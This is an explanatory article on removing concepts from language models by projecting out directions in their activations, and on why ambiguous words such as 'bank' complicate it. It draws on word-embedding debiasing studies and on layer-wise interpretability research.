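# Word meaning, context and the limits of removing concepts by direction

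## What is removal by direction, and why do ambiguous words test it?

Directional removal is a way of deleting a concept from a language model by editing the numbers the model computes as it processes text. A researcher looks for one direction in the space of those numbers that is associated with the concept, then subtracts the part of the model's internal state that lies along it. The aim may be to remove a social bias or knowledge of a hazardous subject. The method is appealing mainly because it requires only one vector and a line of algebra.

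Many words have more than one meaning, which makes removal by direction difficult. "Bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river, and the algebra doesn't guarantee that removing a vector chosen to delete the lending meaning will leave the river meaning intact.

### Inside the model

A language model receives text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It first looks up a list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding, which is the same wherever the token appears. A series of layers then revises the list; a large model can have eighty layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an *activation* and typically contains several thousand numbers.

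Almost every current language model is a transformer, and a transformer layer does its revising by addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write the activation after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_0 + (attention_1 + MLP_1) + … + (attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h_0 is the embedding. The attention part of a layer brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token by itself, and often supplies stored facts. The running total at each token position is the *residual stream*.

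So in "she paid the money into the bank" and "she climbed the muddy bank", the word "bank" starts with the same numbers. Attention has to add the difference in meaning later, by bringing in information from "money" or "muddy". The additive design also makes the residual stream a convenient place to intervene. Every later layer reads from it, so a subtraction at layer 20 affects layer 21 and every layer above, unless one of them adds the removed part back.

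### Concepts as directions

An activation of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A *direction* in that space is a vector v of length one, and the dot product v·x (multiply the matching entries and add up the results) measures how far the activation x extends along v. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, neural networks represent properties of their input as directions like this. In the version that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, made standard, each property, or feature, has its own direction W, and an activation is a weighted sum of the directions of whatever features are present:

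x = a₁W₁ + a₂W₂ + a₃W₃ + …

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, which would score high along directions for "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid" and "peak", and possibly along one for "Matterhorn".

The idea draws heavily on a famous result about word vectors, in which subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Such analogies are less reliable than this example suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, report that one well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on an early test of analogies and under 30% on a larger one. They also distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, from a weak form, that some features are. The strong form has clear counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language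 models arrange in a circle. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because finding features that aren't directions doesn't contradict it.

Their remedy is to ask about one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one set of data. A network trained on records of the board game Othello shows why the exact choice of feature matters. Linear classifiers were only 62–75% accurate at reading from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece. Accuracy rose to 99% when they were used to tell whether the piece was *mine* or *yours*. The network did have a direction for the state of the board, but it was for a slightly different concept from the one people first looked for.

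### Finding a direction

The simplest recipe is the *difference of means*. Collect texts that have the concept and texts that lack it, record the activations at a chosen layer and token position, average each group, and subtract. In the notation of *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), the result is

v = μ_positive − μ_negative

which one then scales to length one.

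The main alternative is a *linear probe*, a classifier that learns a weight for each entry of the activation so that the weighted sum w·x separates the two groups. These weights define a direction. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a probe for factuality in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave Google's Gemma 3 model yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and paired each question with both "Yes" and "No". They recorded the residual stream at the answer word and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the answer was true, holding out a tenth of the questions to test it.

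The two recipes often give different vectors. For example, suppose the activation is (c + n, n), where c is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and n is random noise. The difference of means is (1, 0), because only the first entry changes with the concept. The best probe is (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry, which contains only noise, cancels the noise in the first and leaves exactly c. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe's kind of vector a filter, which shows how to read the concept from activations, and the mean difference a pattern, which shows how activations change with the concept.

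The filter seems better for detection. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that when both groups scatter around their means in the same bell-shaped way, no other score separates them better. The pattern looks safer for specifying a concept. In the two-number case, subtracting the pattern leaves (0, n), which removes c entirely, while subtracting the filter leaves c/2 + n in both entries, so part of the concept remains. The pattern also varies less when estimated from different data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers fitted probes five times on different portions of the same questions. The median cosine (1 means the same direction) between the two least similar of the five was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in another. For mean differences it was 0.99.

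A successful probe shows only that the information can be read from the model. Lee and colleagues stress that this does not show whether the model *uses* the information when it produces its output. Testing that requires an intervention, such as removal.

### Taking the direction out

Given a direction v of length one, directional removal replaces each activation x with

x − (v·x)v

The dot product measures how much of x lies along v, and the subtraction removes that component. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), then v·x = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and the new activation is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with v is zero, so applying the formula again changes nothing.

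The remainder, (0.8, −0.6), is itself a direction, u, at right angles to v. The original activation was two parts v and one part u, and in this ideal case removal deleted the v part and left the u part unchanged. The operation has no inverse, because the activation (2.6, 1.8), which is three parts v and one part u, also becomes (0.8, −0.6), and no later layer can recover which of the two it was.

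*Steering* adds a fixed multiple of the same vector v to an activation to push the model's writing toward the concept or away from it. Steering by −2v would also take (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6). But if the activation is already u, which contains none of the concept, steering moves it to (−0.4, −2.2), two units from u in the direction away from the concept. Removal would leave u unchanged. This is an advantage for anyone who wants to leave unrelated text unaffected, but only if the activations for that text have no component along v.

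Removal by direction predates today's language models. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) applied it to word vectors by finding a gender direction and subtracting the component along it from words that ought to be neutral. *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (2019) gives the version for a bias that spans several directions, which subtracts the component along each. Both methods exempt some words because gender is part of their meaning, and the 2016 paper notes that listing the exempt words may be easier than listing the rest. Because such a list exempts whole words, it cannot protect one meaning of a word while stripping another.

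### Two senses and two triggers

*Polysemy* is when one word has several related meanings, such as the mouth of an animal and the mouth of a river. *Homonymy* is when unrelated meanings share a form, such as skating on ice and the fish called a skate. The line between them can be blurry. Speakers today hear "bank" as two unrelated words, but both go back to the same Germanic root. The lender's name comes from the Italian *banco*, a moneylender's bench, and the river's edge is an older English word. From here on, "polysemy" covers both cases unless the difference matters, and a *sense* is any one of a word's meanings.

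*Polysemanticity* sounds like polysemy, but it is a property of neurons, the individual units inside a network's MLPs, rather than of words. A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example, from an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation has been *superposition*, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in small networks, including one given five features to store in two dimensions. When the features occurred often, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At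 90% it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. This works because rare features seldom occur together, though each feature still interferes slightly with its neighbours.

If features outnumber neurons, some neurons must serve several features, but neurons can also do this when features do not outnumber them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the architecture's axes need not match the directions that training picks. In the worked example above, the first number of an activation receives 0.6 from each unit of v and 0.8 from each unit of u. A neuron consisting of that number alone would respond to both concepts and look polysemantic, even though the concepts have separate directions and removing one leaves the other intact. Directional removal therefore has a problem when directions overlap, not simply when neurons are polysemantic.

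Researchers now disagree about how common polysemantic neurons are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic examples, including his own. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal et al. (2026) accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, and add that whether a neuron qualifies can depend on what counts as a single concept.

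Ambiguous words complicate that last point. Suppose a neuron fires for "bank" in sentences about lenders and in sentences about riversides. By the usual measures, it has two unrelated triggers and counts as evidence of superposition. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, point out that it may have only one trigger, the word form "bank", whatever the word means in the sentence. The two meanings would then belong to the English word, and the network would have compressed nothing. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a similar neuron in a Llama model. It promotes the word "John" in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron appears to have two unrelated jobs if we look only at its inputs, but it has the same effect on the output in both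 cases.

### What one fixed direction takes for granted

Anyone who applies one fixed v to every activation assumes that the concept has one direction, that the direction is the same in every context, and that little else uses it. The following sections test each assumption.

The circle of weekdays shows that a concept need not have a single direction. Similarly, Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that changes refusal, a familiar target in chat models, may be only one of several structures behind that behaviour. An ambiguous word also makes it unclear what the concept is. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a unit of information that stays recognisable across contexts. "Financial institution" fits this definition but "bank" does not, and someone who gathers examples by searching for "bank" will collect two concepts under one label.

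Lampinen and colleagues found that answers on the factual side of their direction at the start of a conversation could be on the non-factual side some turns later. Their conversations were unusual, with a model discussing its own consciousness or declaring itself a god. Ambiguous words raise the same worry in ordinary prose, because a few neighbouring words can change their meaning.

The word "bank" most clearly strains the assumption that little else uses the direction. In a made-up example, an activation has three entries, for finance, rivers and the word form "bank". A lender's bank is (1, 0, 1) and a river bank is (0, 1, 1). To delete finance, a researcher averages the activations for sentences about lenders' banks and subtracts the average for sentences about cooking, which score zero on all three entries. The difference, (1, 0, 1), includes the word form, so removing that direction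 changes the river bank to (−0.5, 1, 0.5). The river entry is unchanged, but the word-form entry has halved and the finance entry has dropped from zero to a negative value.

Contrasting lenders' banks with river banks cancels out the word form. The difference is then (1, −1, 0), but removing that direction sends both the lender's bank and the river bank to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1).

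## How does one fixed vector hold several meanings of a word?

Before transformers, most language software gave each word a single vector and used it in every sentence. The best-known methods, word2vec and GloVe, learn these vectors from a large body of text, using only which words occur near which others. Words with similar surroundings get similar vectors, so "river" ends up near "stream". "Bank" occurs in two different kinds of surroundings but gets only one vector.

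Fixed word vectors are simpler than language models, and researchers have studied them for longer. Current language models still use fixed vectors as their token embeddings.

The vector for "mole" should be close to the vectors for "birthmark" and "counterspy", but those two should not be close to each other. Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius (2020) point out in *Topology of Word Embeddings* that no vector can meet all three conditions. However, a vector can be fairly close to both senses. If the vectors for two senses are at right angles, a vector halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each, whereas two random directions in 300 dimensions usually have a cosine near zero.

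Jakubowski and colleagues describe an ambiguous word as a pinch point, where separate regions of meaning are joined, and their measure of pinching correlates with a word's number of meanings. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, found irregular points in the embedding tables of four language models and suggested that ambiguity may explain some of them. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because many of the irregular tokens were word fragments with little meaning of their own.

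### A weighted sum of senses

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, worked out what the compromise looks like. Imagine someone who goes through the whole training text and relabels every "bank" as bank₁ (the lender) or bank₂ (the riverside), then trains a vector for each while keeping all the other words' vectors fixed. Arora and colleagues proved that, under a simple model of text, the ordinary vector for "bank" is close to a weighted average of these two:

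v_bank ≈ [f₁/(f₁ + f₂)] v_bank₁ + [f₂/(f₁ + f₂)] v_bank₂

Here f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of times the two senses occur.

In the model, every short stretch of text has a topic, represented by a vector c. The chance that a word w appears is proportional to exp(c·v_w), which favours words whose vectors point the same way as c. The proof compares two guesses of c. The best guess given all the words in the stretch is a linear function of the sum of their vectors, while the best guess given only that the stretch contains "bank" is a linear function of v_bank. Averaged over every stretch that contains "bank", the first guess must equal the second. So v_bank is a linear function of the average of those sums, and the same function works for every word.

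If 80% of those stretches are about lending, the average surroundings are 0.8 times the lending average plus 0.2 times the riverside average. Because the function from surroundings to vectors is linear, the word's vector is the same weighted sum of the lending and riverside vectors.

The model has no grammar or word order, so the result needed testing on real vectors. In one test, Arora and colleagues made ambiguous words by picking pairs of words at random and replacing both members of each pair with a single invented word throughout the text. They then trained a vector for each invented word and compared it with the one predicted from the vectors for the original two words. With GloVe, the average cosine between the trained and predicted vectors was 0.91 for both ten pairs and a thousand. It was still 0.77 for 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary.

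Real senses fit less closely. The researchers built a rough vector for each sense from its definition and example sentences in WordNet, a dictionary database, then measured how close each word's vector came to some weighted sum of its sense vectors. The average cosine was between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the type of word vector. A random vector in 300 dimensions would score only about 0.1 against three senses. Still, a cosine of 0.75 leaves over 40% of the vector's squared length unexplained, perhaps partly because the sense vectors were rough.

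In *Probing for Semantic Classes*, Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019) checked the weights. They used Wikipedia links to label each use of a word by type, so that "apple" is sometimes a food and sometimes an organisation, and trained classifiers to predict the types from the word's vector. The classifiers did best on vectors that added up the senses equally and worst on vectors that weighted them by frequency. Ordinary trained vectors came in between, so they seem to give rare senses a little more weight than the theorem predicts. Even so, the classifiers' success dropped sharply for senses that make up less than about 30% of a word's uses, which would include a river sense at 20%.

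### Discourse atoms

Knowing that a vector is a weighted sum does not reveal its parts, because any vector can be written as a sum in endlessly many ways. Arora and colleagues narrowed the choice by making different words share parts. They used sparse coding to find a set of unit vectors such that every word's vector is close to a weighted sum of at most five of them. About 2,000 unit vectors worked best. They call these vectors *discourse atoms* because each corresponds roughly to a topic. For example, the words nearest to one atom include "orchestra", "philharmonic" and "conductor".

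The five atoms for "tie" concern clothing, league seasons, drawn matches, electrical wiring and opera singers. The opera atom looks like a mistake, and the researchers report that the last one or two atoms are often mistakes. The atoms for "spring" concern times of year, car suspension, flowers, creeks and weather.

Deleting the creek atom to remove one meaning of "spring" also changes the vectors for "creek", "brook" and "river", which are among the atom's nearest words. There are 2,000 atoms in 300 dimensions, so many of them must also overlap.

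### Removing a direction from "bank"

For a worked example, let F and R be unit vectors for finance and rivers, at right angles to each other, and let

v_bank = 0.8F + 0.2R

Someone who wants to remove "bank" might project out the direction of v_bank. This reduces the word's own vector to zero, deleting both senses, but it also changes other words. The unit vector along v_bank is about 0.97F + 0.24R. If "loan" is simply F, removal turns it into 0.06F − 0.24R, which has almost no finance left and a negative river component. If "shore" is simply R, it becomes 0.94R − 0.24F, which keeps most of its meaning but has a negative finance component where it had none before.

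A more careful researcher might remove only R, the river sense. That leaves "bank" as 0.8F, with the financial sense intact because F and R are at right angles. If their cosine were 0.3, removing R would change F to F − 0.3R, and F would lose 9% of its squared length. A more general formula for this damage comes later.

Even if the two senses of "bank" are exactly at right angles, removing the river direction R deletes the river sense from every word that has one, and leaves only the other sense of "bank". "Shore" is reduced to zero. If "stream" is 0.8R + 0.6V, where V stands for online video, only the video part remains.

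This spread is useful in some applications. Widdows (2003), in *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval*, proposed the same kind of projection for search engines. Someone shopping for a suit, for example, could remove the direction of "lawsuit" from the vector for "suit". Pages about courts and attorneys would then drop down the ranking too, even if they never used the word "lawsuit", which would help the shopper. The spread is a drawback for someone who wants to delete one meaning and leave the rest of the vocabulary alone.

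### Removing a gender direction

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, ambiguity was already a problem in finding a gender direction to remove. The paper used word2vec vectors trained on Google News and ten pairs of words, including she–he, woman–man and mother–father. If the words in each pair differed only in gender, and gender were a single direction, the difference vectors for all ten pairs would be parallel.

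Pairs like these were not parallel, and the researchers give polysemy as one reason. "Grandfather" is also a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation", meaning to let an old arrangement stand when the rules change. "Man" can be a verb or an exclamation. Other reasons are that different pairs come with different stereotypes and that any finite body of text adds noise.

To get one direction from the ten differences, the researchers computed their principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which the differences vary most. It accounted for most of the variation, far more than it would for random vectors, and the researchers took it as the gender direction g.

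The next step, which they call *neutralize*, is directional removal along g, followed by rescaling to length one. They used dictionary definitions to help pick 218 words to exempt, such as "queen", then used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 words in a vocabulary of three million. For a word with several senses, they looked up only the most frequent one. They knew this was a simplification, and one of their examples is "nursing", which is a gender-neutral profession but can also mean breastfeeding.

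A list of whole words has to treat all of a word's meanings alike. In *Sense Embeddings are also Biased*, Zhou, Kaneko and Bollegala (2022) measured how far a word's senses can differ in social bias, using sets of vectors with a separate vector for each sense. In one set, "black" scored 4.64 for bias in its racial sense and 1.64 as a colour. A single vector averaged over the word's senses scored 5.36 for both. In a second set, the two senses scored closer together, at 5.67 and 4.83.

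Zhou and colleagues also compared sense vectors with a gender direction. The noun "nurse" leaned strongly female, and verb senses of occupation words were generally less gendered than the nouns. Based on dictionary definitions, the verb "nurse" should be more female than the noun, since it can mean breastfeeding. Even a sense-by-sense list of exceptions might therefore not match the gender associations in the vectors.

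The last step, *equalize*, adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". It gives both words the average of their components outside the gender direction, then places them at equal distances on either side of zero along g. The neutralised "babysit" is then equally close to both words.

If a word's vector is a weighted sum of its meanings, equalising two words also averages meanings that have nothing to do with gender. Suppose "grandfather" has a component of 0.1 along a direction for legal exemptions and "grandmother" has none. After equalising, both have 0.05, so "grandmother" carries as much of the legal meaning as "grandfather". The researchers acknowledge that a language model might need to give "to grandfather a regulation" a higher probability than "to grandmother a regulation", and that equalising removes this distinction. They also offer a gentler alternative, *soften*, which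 balances removal against keeping the original relations between words, but it reduced bias less.

The full procedure worked well by the researchers' main measure. They used the vectors to generate 150 analogies to "she is to he", and crowd workers judged 19% of them stereotyped before removal and 6% after. The original vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to …" with "nurse", and the edited ones with "physician". Appropriate analogies remained, such as ovarian cancer for "she" and prostate cancer for "he".

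The general quality of the vectors hardly changed either. On two tests of whether related words have similar vectors, the scores went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1. The score on an analogy test stayed at 57.0.

These averages were unlikely to reflect the loss of a rare verb. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues note that similarity tests tend to cover only the majority sense of each word. They also found that frequency-weighted sums did better than equal sums on all five language tasks they tried, such as judging whether a review is positive. With the equal sum, a classifier labeled "Friday" a place because there is a Friday Mountain. The loss of a rare sense may therefore do little harm in many applications, but a steady benchmark score doesn't show that the rare senses are still in the vector.

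### Gender after the projection

The "grandfather" example suggests that the procedure removes too much. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that it also leaves gender information behind. They took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly male and the 500 that had leaned most strongly female, excluding words gendered by definition. An algorithm then sorted the edited vectors into two clusters without gender labels, and the clusters matched the words' original leanings with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the edit.

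They also trained a classifier on 1,000 edited vectors to predict which way each word had leaned before the edit. It was right for 89% of 4,000 other words, down from 98% with the original vectors. The classifier could draw curved boundaries, so it could use patterns that a linear probe would miss.

Gonen and Goldberg explain that debiasing leaves most pairs of words about as similar as they were. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which also leaned female. After debiasing, the proportion of male-leaning words among a word's neighbours had a correlation of 0.69 with the word's original leaning, compared with 0.74 before.

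The 2016 paper had already described this kind of indirect bias. On a scale from softball to football, "receptionist" was among the five occupations nearest the softball end, and the researchers estimated that gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". After they removed the gender direction, "receptionist" left the top five, but "bookkeeper" stayed.

Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's association with gender but "does not determine it". In the weighted-sum picture, "nurse" also has components for topics such as hospitals and care. If those topics occur more often alongside women in the training text, a classifier can use these components to infer the gender association after g is removed. Removing these components too would hide the association better but would also delete much of what "nurse" means.

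## Where inside a language model are a word's senses told apart?

A language model's input layer represents "bank" as the same mixture of meanings in every sentence, and later layers bring that representation closer to one sense. Removing a direction therefore affects "bank" differently depending on the layer and token position where it is removed.

### How attention adds context

The attention part of a layer consists of several *heads* working in parallel. Each head has three learned matrices, called query, key and value. In "she climbed the muddy bank", a head multiplies the activation at "bank" by the query matrix to get a query vector, and the activation at each word up to and including "bank" by the key matrix to get a key vector for that word. Each word's score is the dot product of its key vector with the query vector, divided by a constant. The head then raises e to the power of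 each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to one. This step is called *softmax*.

Suppose "muddy" scores 2 and the other four words, including "bank" itself, score 0. Since e² is about 7.4, "muddy" gets a weight of 7.4/(7.4 + 4), or 65%, and the others get 9% each. The head multiplies each word's activation by the value matrix, averages the results using these weights, multiplies the average by another matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at "bank". In "she paid the money into the bank", the same head might give most of its weight to "money". The next layer would then receive a different activation for "bank" in each sentence.

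Vijayakumar, van Genabith and Ostermann (2024), in *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers*, examined the parts of a layer separately in BERT, a 2018 model that processes a sentence in both directions at once. They compared each ambiguous word's vectors in pairs of sentences that use it differently. The average cosine between the two vectors was 0.63 for the output of attention and 0.86 for the output of the whole layer, which also includes the input from the layer below. The layer outputs also had an average cosine of 0.52 with the word's fixed input vector, so they still carried much of the word's form along with its context.

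Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for the attention heads that bring in the context and for when in training they appear. They used Pythia, a family of models with public snapshots taken throughout training, and sentence pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". They scored each model by how well the distance between its two activations for the shared word predicted people's ratings of how related the two uses are. The smallest model, with 14 million parameters, explained 15% of the variation in the ratings, and a model with 410 million explained 52%, compared with a human level of 64%.

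The small model nearly reached its final score after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps. Around the same time, two heads in its third layer began to give much of their attention to the cue, the word that settles the sense. One eventually gave it an average weight of 0.76. However, when the researchers changed "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb", this head mostly attended to "of". It had apparently learned to attend to the previous word, which was the cue in the original sentences. The other head still attended to "friendly", but neither gave the cue much weight when it was a verb, as in "He swung the bat". The larger model had a few heads that attended to the cue in all of these arrangements.

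Disabling the two heads in the small model lowered its score much more than disabling two others in the same layer. In the larger model, disabling the six most promising heads had a tiny effect on average and none in the layer with the best score, probably because many heads do overlapping work. It is also unclear whether these heads specialise in ambiguous words, since they might treat "marinated pork" in the same way. Editing one head would probably not be enough to control a word's sense.

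### When the cue comes after the word

Most current language models read from left to right, so each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In "by the river, the bank", attention can bring information from "river" into the activation at "bank". In "the bank by the river", "river" comes after "bank", so the activation at "bank" is exactly the same as in "the bank by the cash machine", however many layers the model has.

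In the second phrase, "river" comes after "bank", so the model can represent the intended sense only from "river" onward. At "river", attention can combine information from both words, and later tokens can draw on both. Rivière and Trott left verbs out of their main test because the cue to a verb's sense can come after it, as in "broke the promise".

There are ways around this limit. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that enabling two-way attention in Llama, Meta's family of models, improved how a word's activation represented the words to its right, but seemed to weaken its representation of the words to its left. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) uses a simpler method, feeding the text in twice. The second "bank" then comes after the first "river", so its activation can reflect the word "river". Both methods are mainly for producing a good vector for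 a text, and a model that is writing a reply normally gets the text only once.

A researcher might find a direction for the river sense of "bank" from phrases like "the muddy bank" and subtract it only at the word "bank". This would not delete the sense in "the bank by the river", because the model processes "bank" before it reaches "river", the word that settles the sense. The researcher would also have to subtract the direction at later tokens, but their activations carry the rest of the sentence's meaning too, so the subtraction could remove more unrelated information.

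The choice of layer also matters. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) studied errors in which a model loses track of a word's sense. They gave the nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 short prompts ending in a yes/no question. In one, the speaker has a fishing rod and sees a bank, and the model has to say whether the bank is a geographical feature. The model was scored as correct only if it also answered correctly when asked whether the bank was a financial institution. Adding unrelated sentences to the prompt sharply reduced its accuracy.

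The tokens of the question attended to "bank" mostly in the middle layers, and by about layer 20 the researchers could read the model's eventual answer from the last token. They then blocked attention to the fishing-rod sentence, five layers at a time. Blocking it in the early layers lowered accuracy, but blocking it beyond about the halfway point made no difference. Lepori and colleagues describe the process as a race, because information about the fishing rod has to reach "bank" before the question's tokens use "bank", and any later change to "bank" has no effect on the answer.

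A removal has to meet the same deadline. Subtracting the river component from "bank" at layer 30 would probably be too late, because the question's tokens would already have copied it. Subtracting it at layer 3 might be too early, because attention could copy it back from "fishing rod" at layer 10. Subtracting it at every layer and position avoids both problems, but also creates the most opportunities to damage something else.

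### Many vectors for one word

Even when the cue comes first, a model doesn't simply switch between one fixed vector for lenders and another for riversides. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) examined three early models, BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. For each word, he measured how much of the variance in its activations across at least five contexts a single direction could explain. This is an upper limit on how well one fixed vector could represent the word in all those contexts. After he subtracted the figure for randomly chosen words, the average was under 5% in every layer of all three models.

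The words whose activations varied most included "the", "of" and "to", which appear in all kinds of sentences but aren't usually considered ambiguous. Ethayarajh concluded that a word's activations vary because its contexts vary, rather than because it has many meanings. The distance between two activations for "bank" therefore reflects everything that differs between the two sentences, and the word's sense may be a small part of that.

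A small part can still be consistent enough to use. In *LMMS Reloaded*, Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados (2022) tested BERT and three related models, in 14 versions altogether. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each sense over sentences in which people had labelled the senses. They then matched each new use of a word to whichever of that word's senses had the closest average.

The last layer never scored highest. In the large version of BERT, the score rose from 53% at the input to 75% near the top, then fell to 72% at the last layer. In the large version of XLNet, the best layer was closer to the input than to the output. Loureiro and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which the program had to choose from the senses of every word in the dictionary. The best layers for this test were consistently lower. The researchers attribute this to information about the word's form,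 which helps on this test and is stronger in the lower layers.

### Distances peak in the middle layers

All of Loureiro and colleagues' models came from the BERT era. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied three models that read from left to right: GPT-2 Small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers). They put each ambiguous word in two sentences and measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between the word's two activations. For words with unrelated meanings, the table gives the average distance for GPT-2 and the median for the other two models.

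| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

In all three models the two uses were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved partly back together in the later layers. The results were much the same for words with related meanings, such as "mouse" the animal and "mouse" the device.

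The researchers also used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to the activation at each layer, to see what the model would predict as the next word if it stopped there. The difference between the two sets of predictions grew through the layers and was largest in the late ones, where the activations had moved closer together.

These two trends are compatible. Suppose the activations for two senses are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. If later layers add a third entry of 2 to both, they become (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), and their cosine rises to 0.8. Their difference in the first two entries is still (1, −1), so an output step that used only those entries would still give different predictions. Projecting out that difference would still merge the two senses. A smaller angle between the senses late in the model therefore doesn't mean there is less to remove.

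Scott and colleagues used *activation patching* to test whether the activations affect the output. They replaced a word's activation in the second sentence with its activation from the first, then counted how many of the model's top ten predictions matched those for the first sentence. For words with unrelated meanings, 23–34% of predictions matched after a swap in the early layers, 66–79% in the middle layers and 95–97% in the late layers.

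The late result is unsurprising if the model predicts the next word from the swapped position, because no computation remains after the last layer and a swap there must carry over the other sentence's predictions completely. The early result is more informative. The researchers had chosen pairs whose top predictions overlapped by less than 40% before any swap, so early swaps changed little. Later layers could presumably use the earlier cue to restore the original sense, and they might undo an early removal of a concept in the same way.

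In a third test, the researchers set the activations at one layer to zero and measured how much of the separation between the two uses disappeared from later layers. In GPT-2, nearly all of it disappeared when they zeroed a layer in the first half, but only about 10% did when they zeroed a late layer. In Qwen, the effect dropped similarly after about layer 30. In Llama, zeroing a layer reduced the distance between the activations by only 4–14%, yet it almost eliminated the difference between the predictions, even in late layers. The researchers have no explanation for Llama's different result, given that it shares most of its design with Qwen. The layers that work well for removing a concept may therefore differ between models.

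Some of the sentence pairs are a problem for the distance results. One pair is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". In the first sentence, only "The" comes before "bank", so the activation at "bank" contains nothing about the river. Many of the patching pairs avoid this problem because the cue comes before the ambiguous word, as in "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money".

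As a check, Scott and colleagues measured the distance between uses of "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". Distances for such pairs in Llama were between 0.11 and 0.22, far below those for ambiguous words, so word order can't be the whole explanation. But the reordered sentences share all their words, unlike the sentences about banks, so differences in the surrounding words could still contribute. A stricter check would use two unrelated sentences in which "bank" has the same sense.

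Another worry is that all words may move closer together in late layers. Ethayarajh found this in GPT-2, where the average cosine similarity between two random words was almost one in the last layer. Scott and colleagues didn't correct for this crowding, but they cite research finding that words in left-to-right models crowd together most in the middle layers, which would hide a peak there rather than create one. They also cite Ma and colleagues (2025), who did correct for it and still found a rise and a late fall in the Llama and Qwen families. That evidence counts against dismissing the peak in those two models, but the late fall in GPT-2 is less certain.

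### Sense probes dip in the middle layers

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained a linear probe at each layer of two 12-billion-parameter Gemma models to predict a word's sense from its activation. The probes did worse at middle depth and partly recovered later, but the late layers were no better than the early ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the middle layers separated senses best.

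The dip may have more to do with word forms than with senses. The probe had to choose among the 1,000 most common senses of all the words in its training data, so it had to identify the word as well as its meaning. Rizwan and colleagues found that a word's identity was also hardest to read at middle depth. A probe could therefore confuse "bank" with "shore" in those layers even if the two senses of "bank" were far apart. Layers with more information about word form also had an advantage in Loureiro and colleagues' test with the whole dictionary. The dip might disappear if the probe had to choose only between the senses of "bank".

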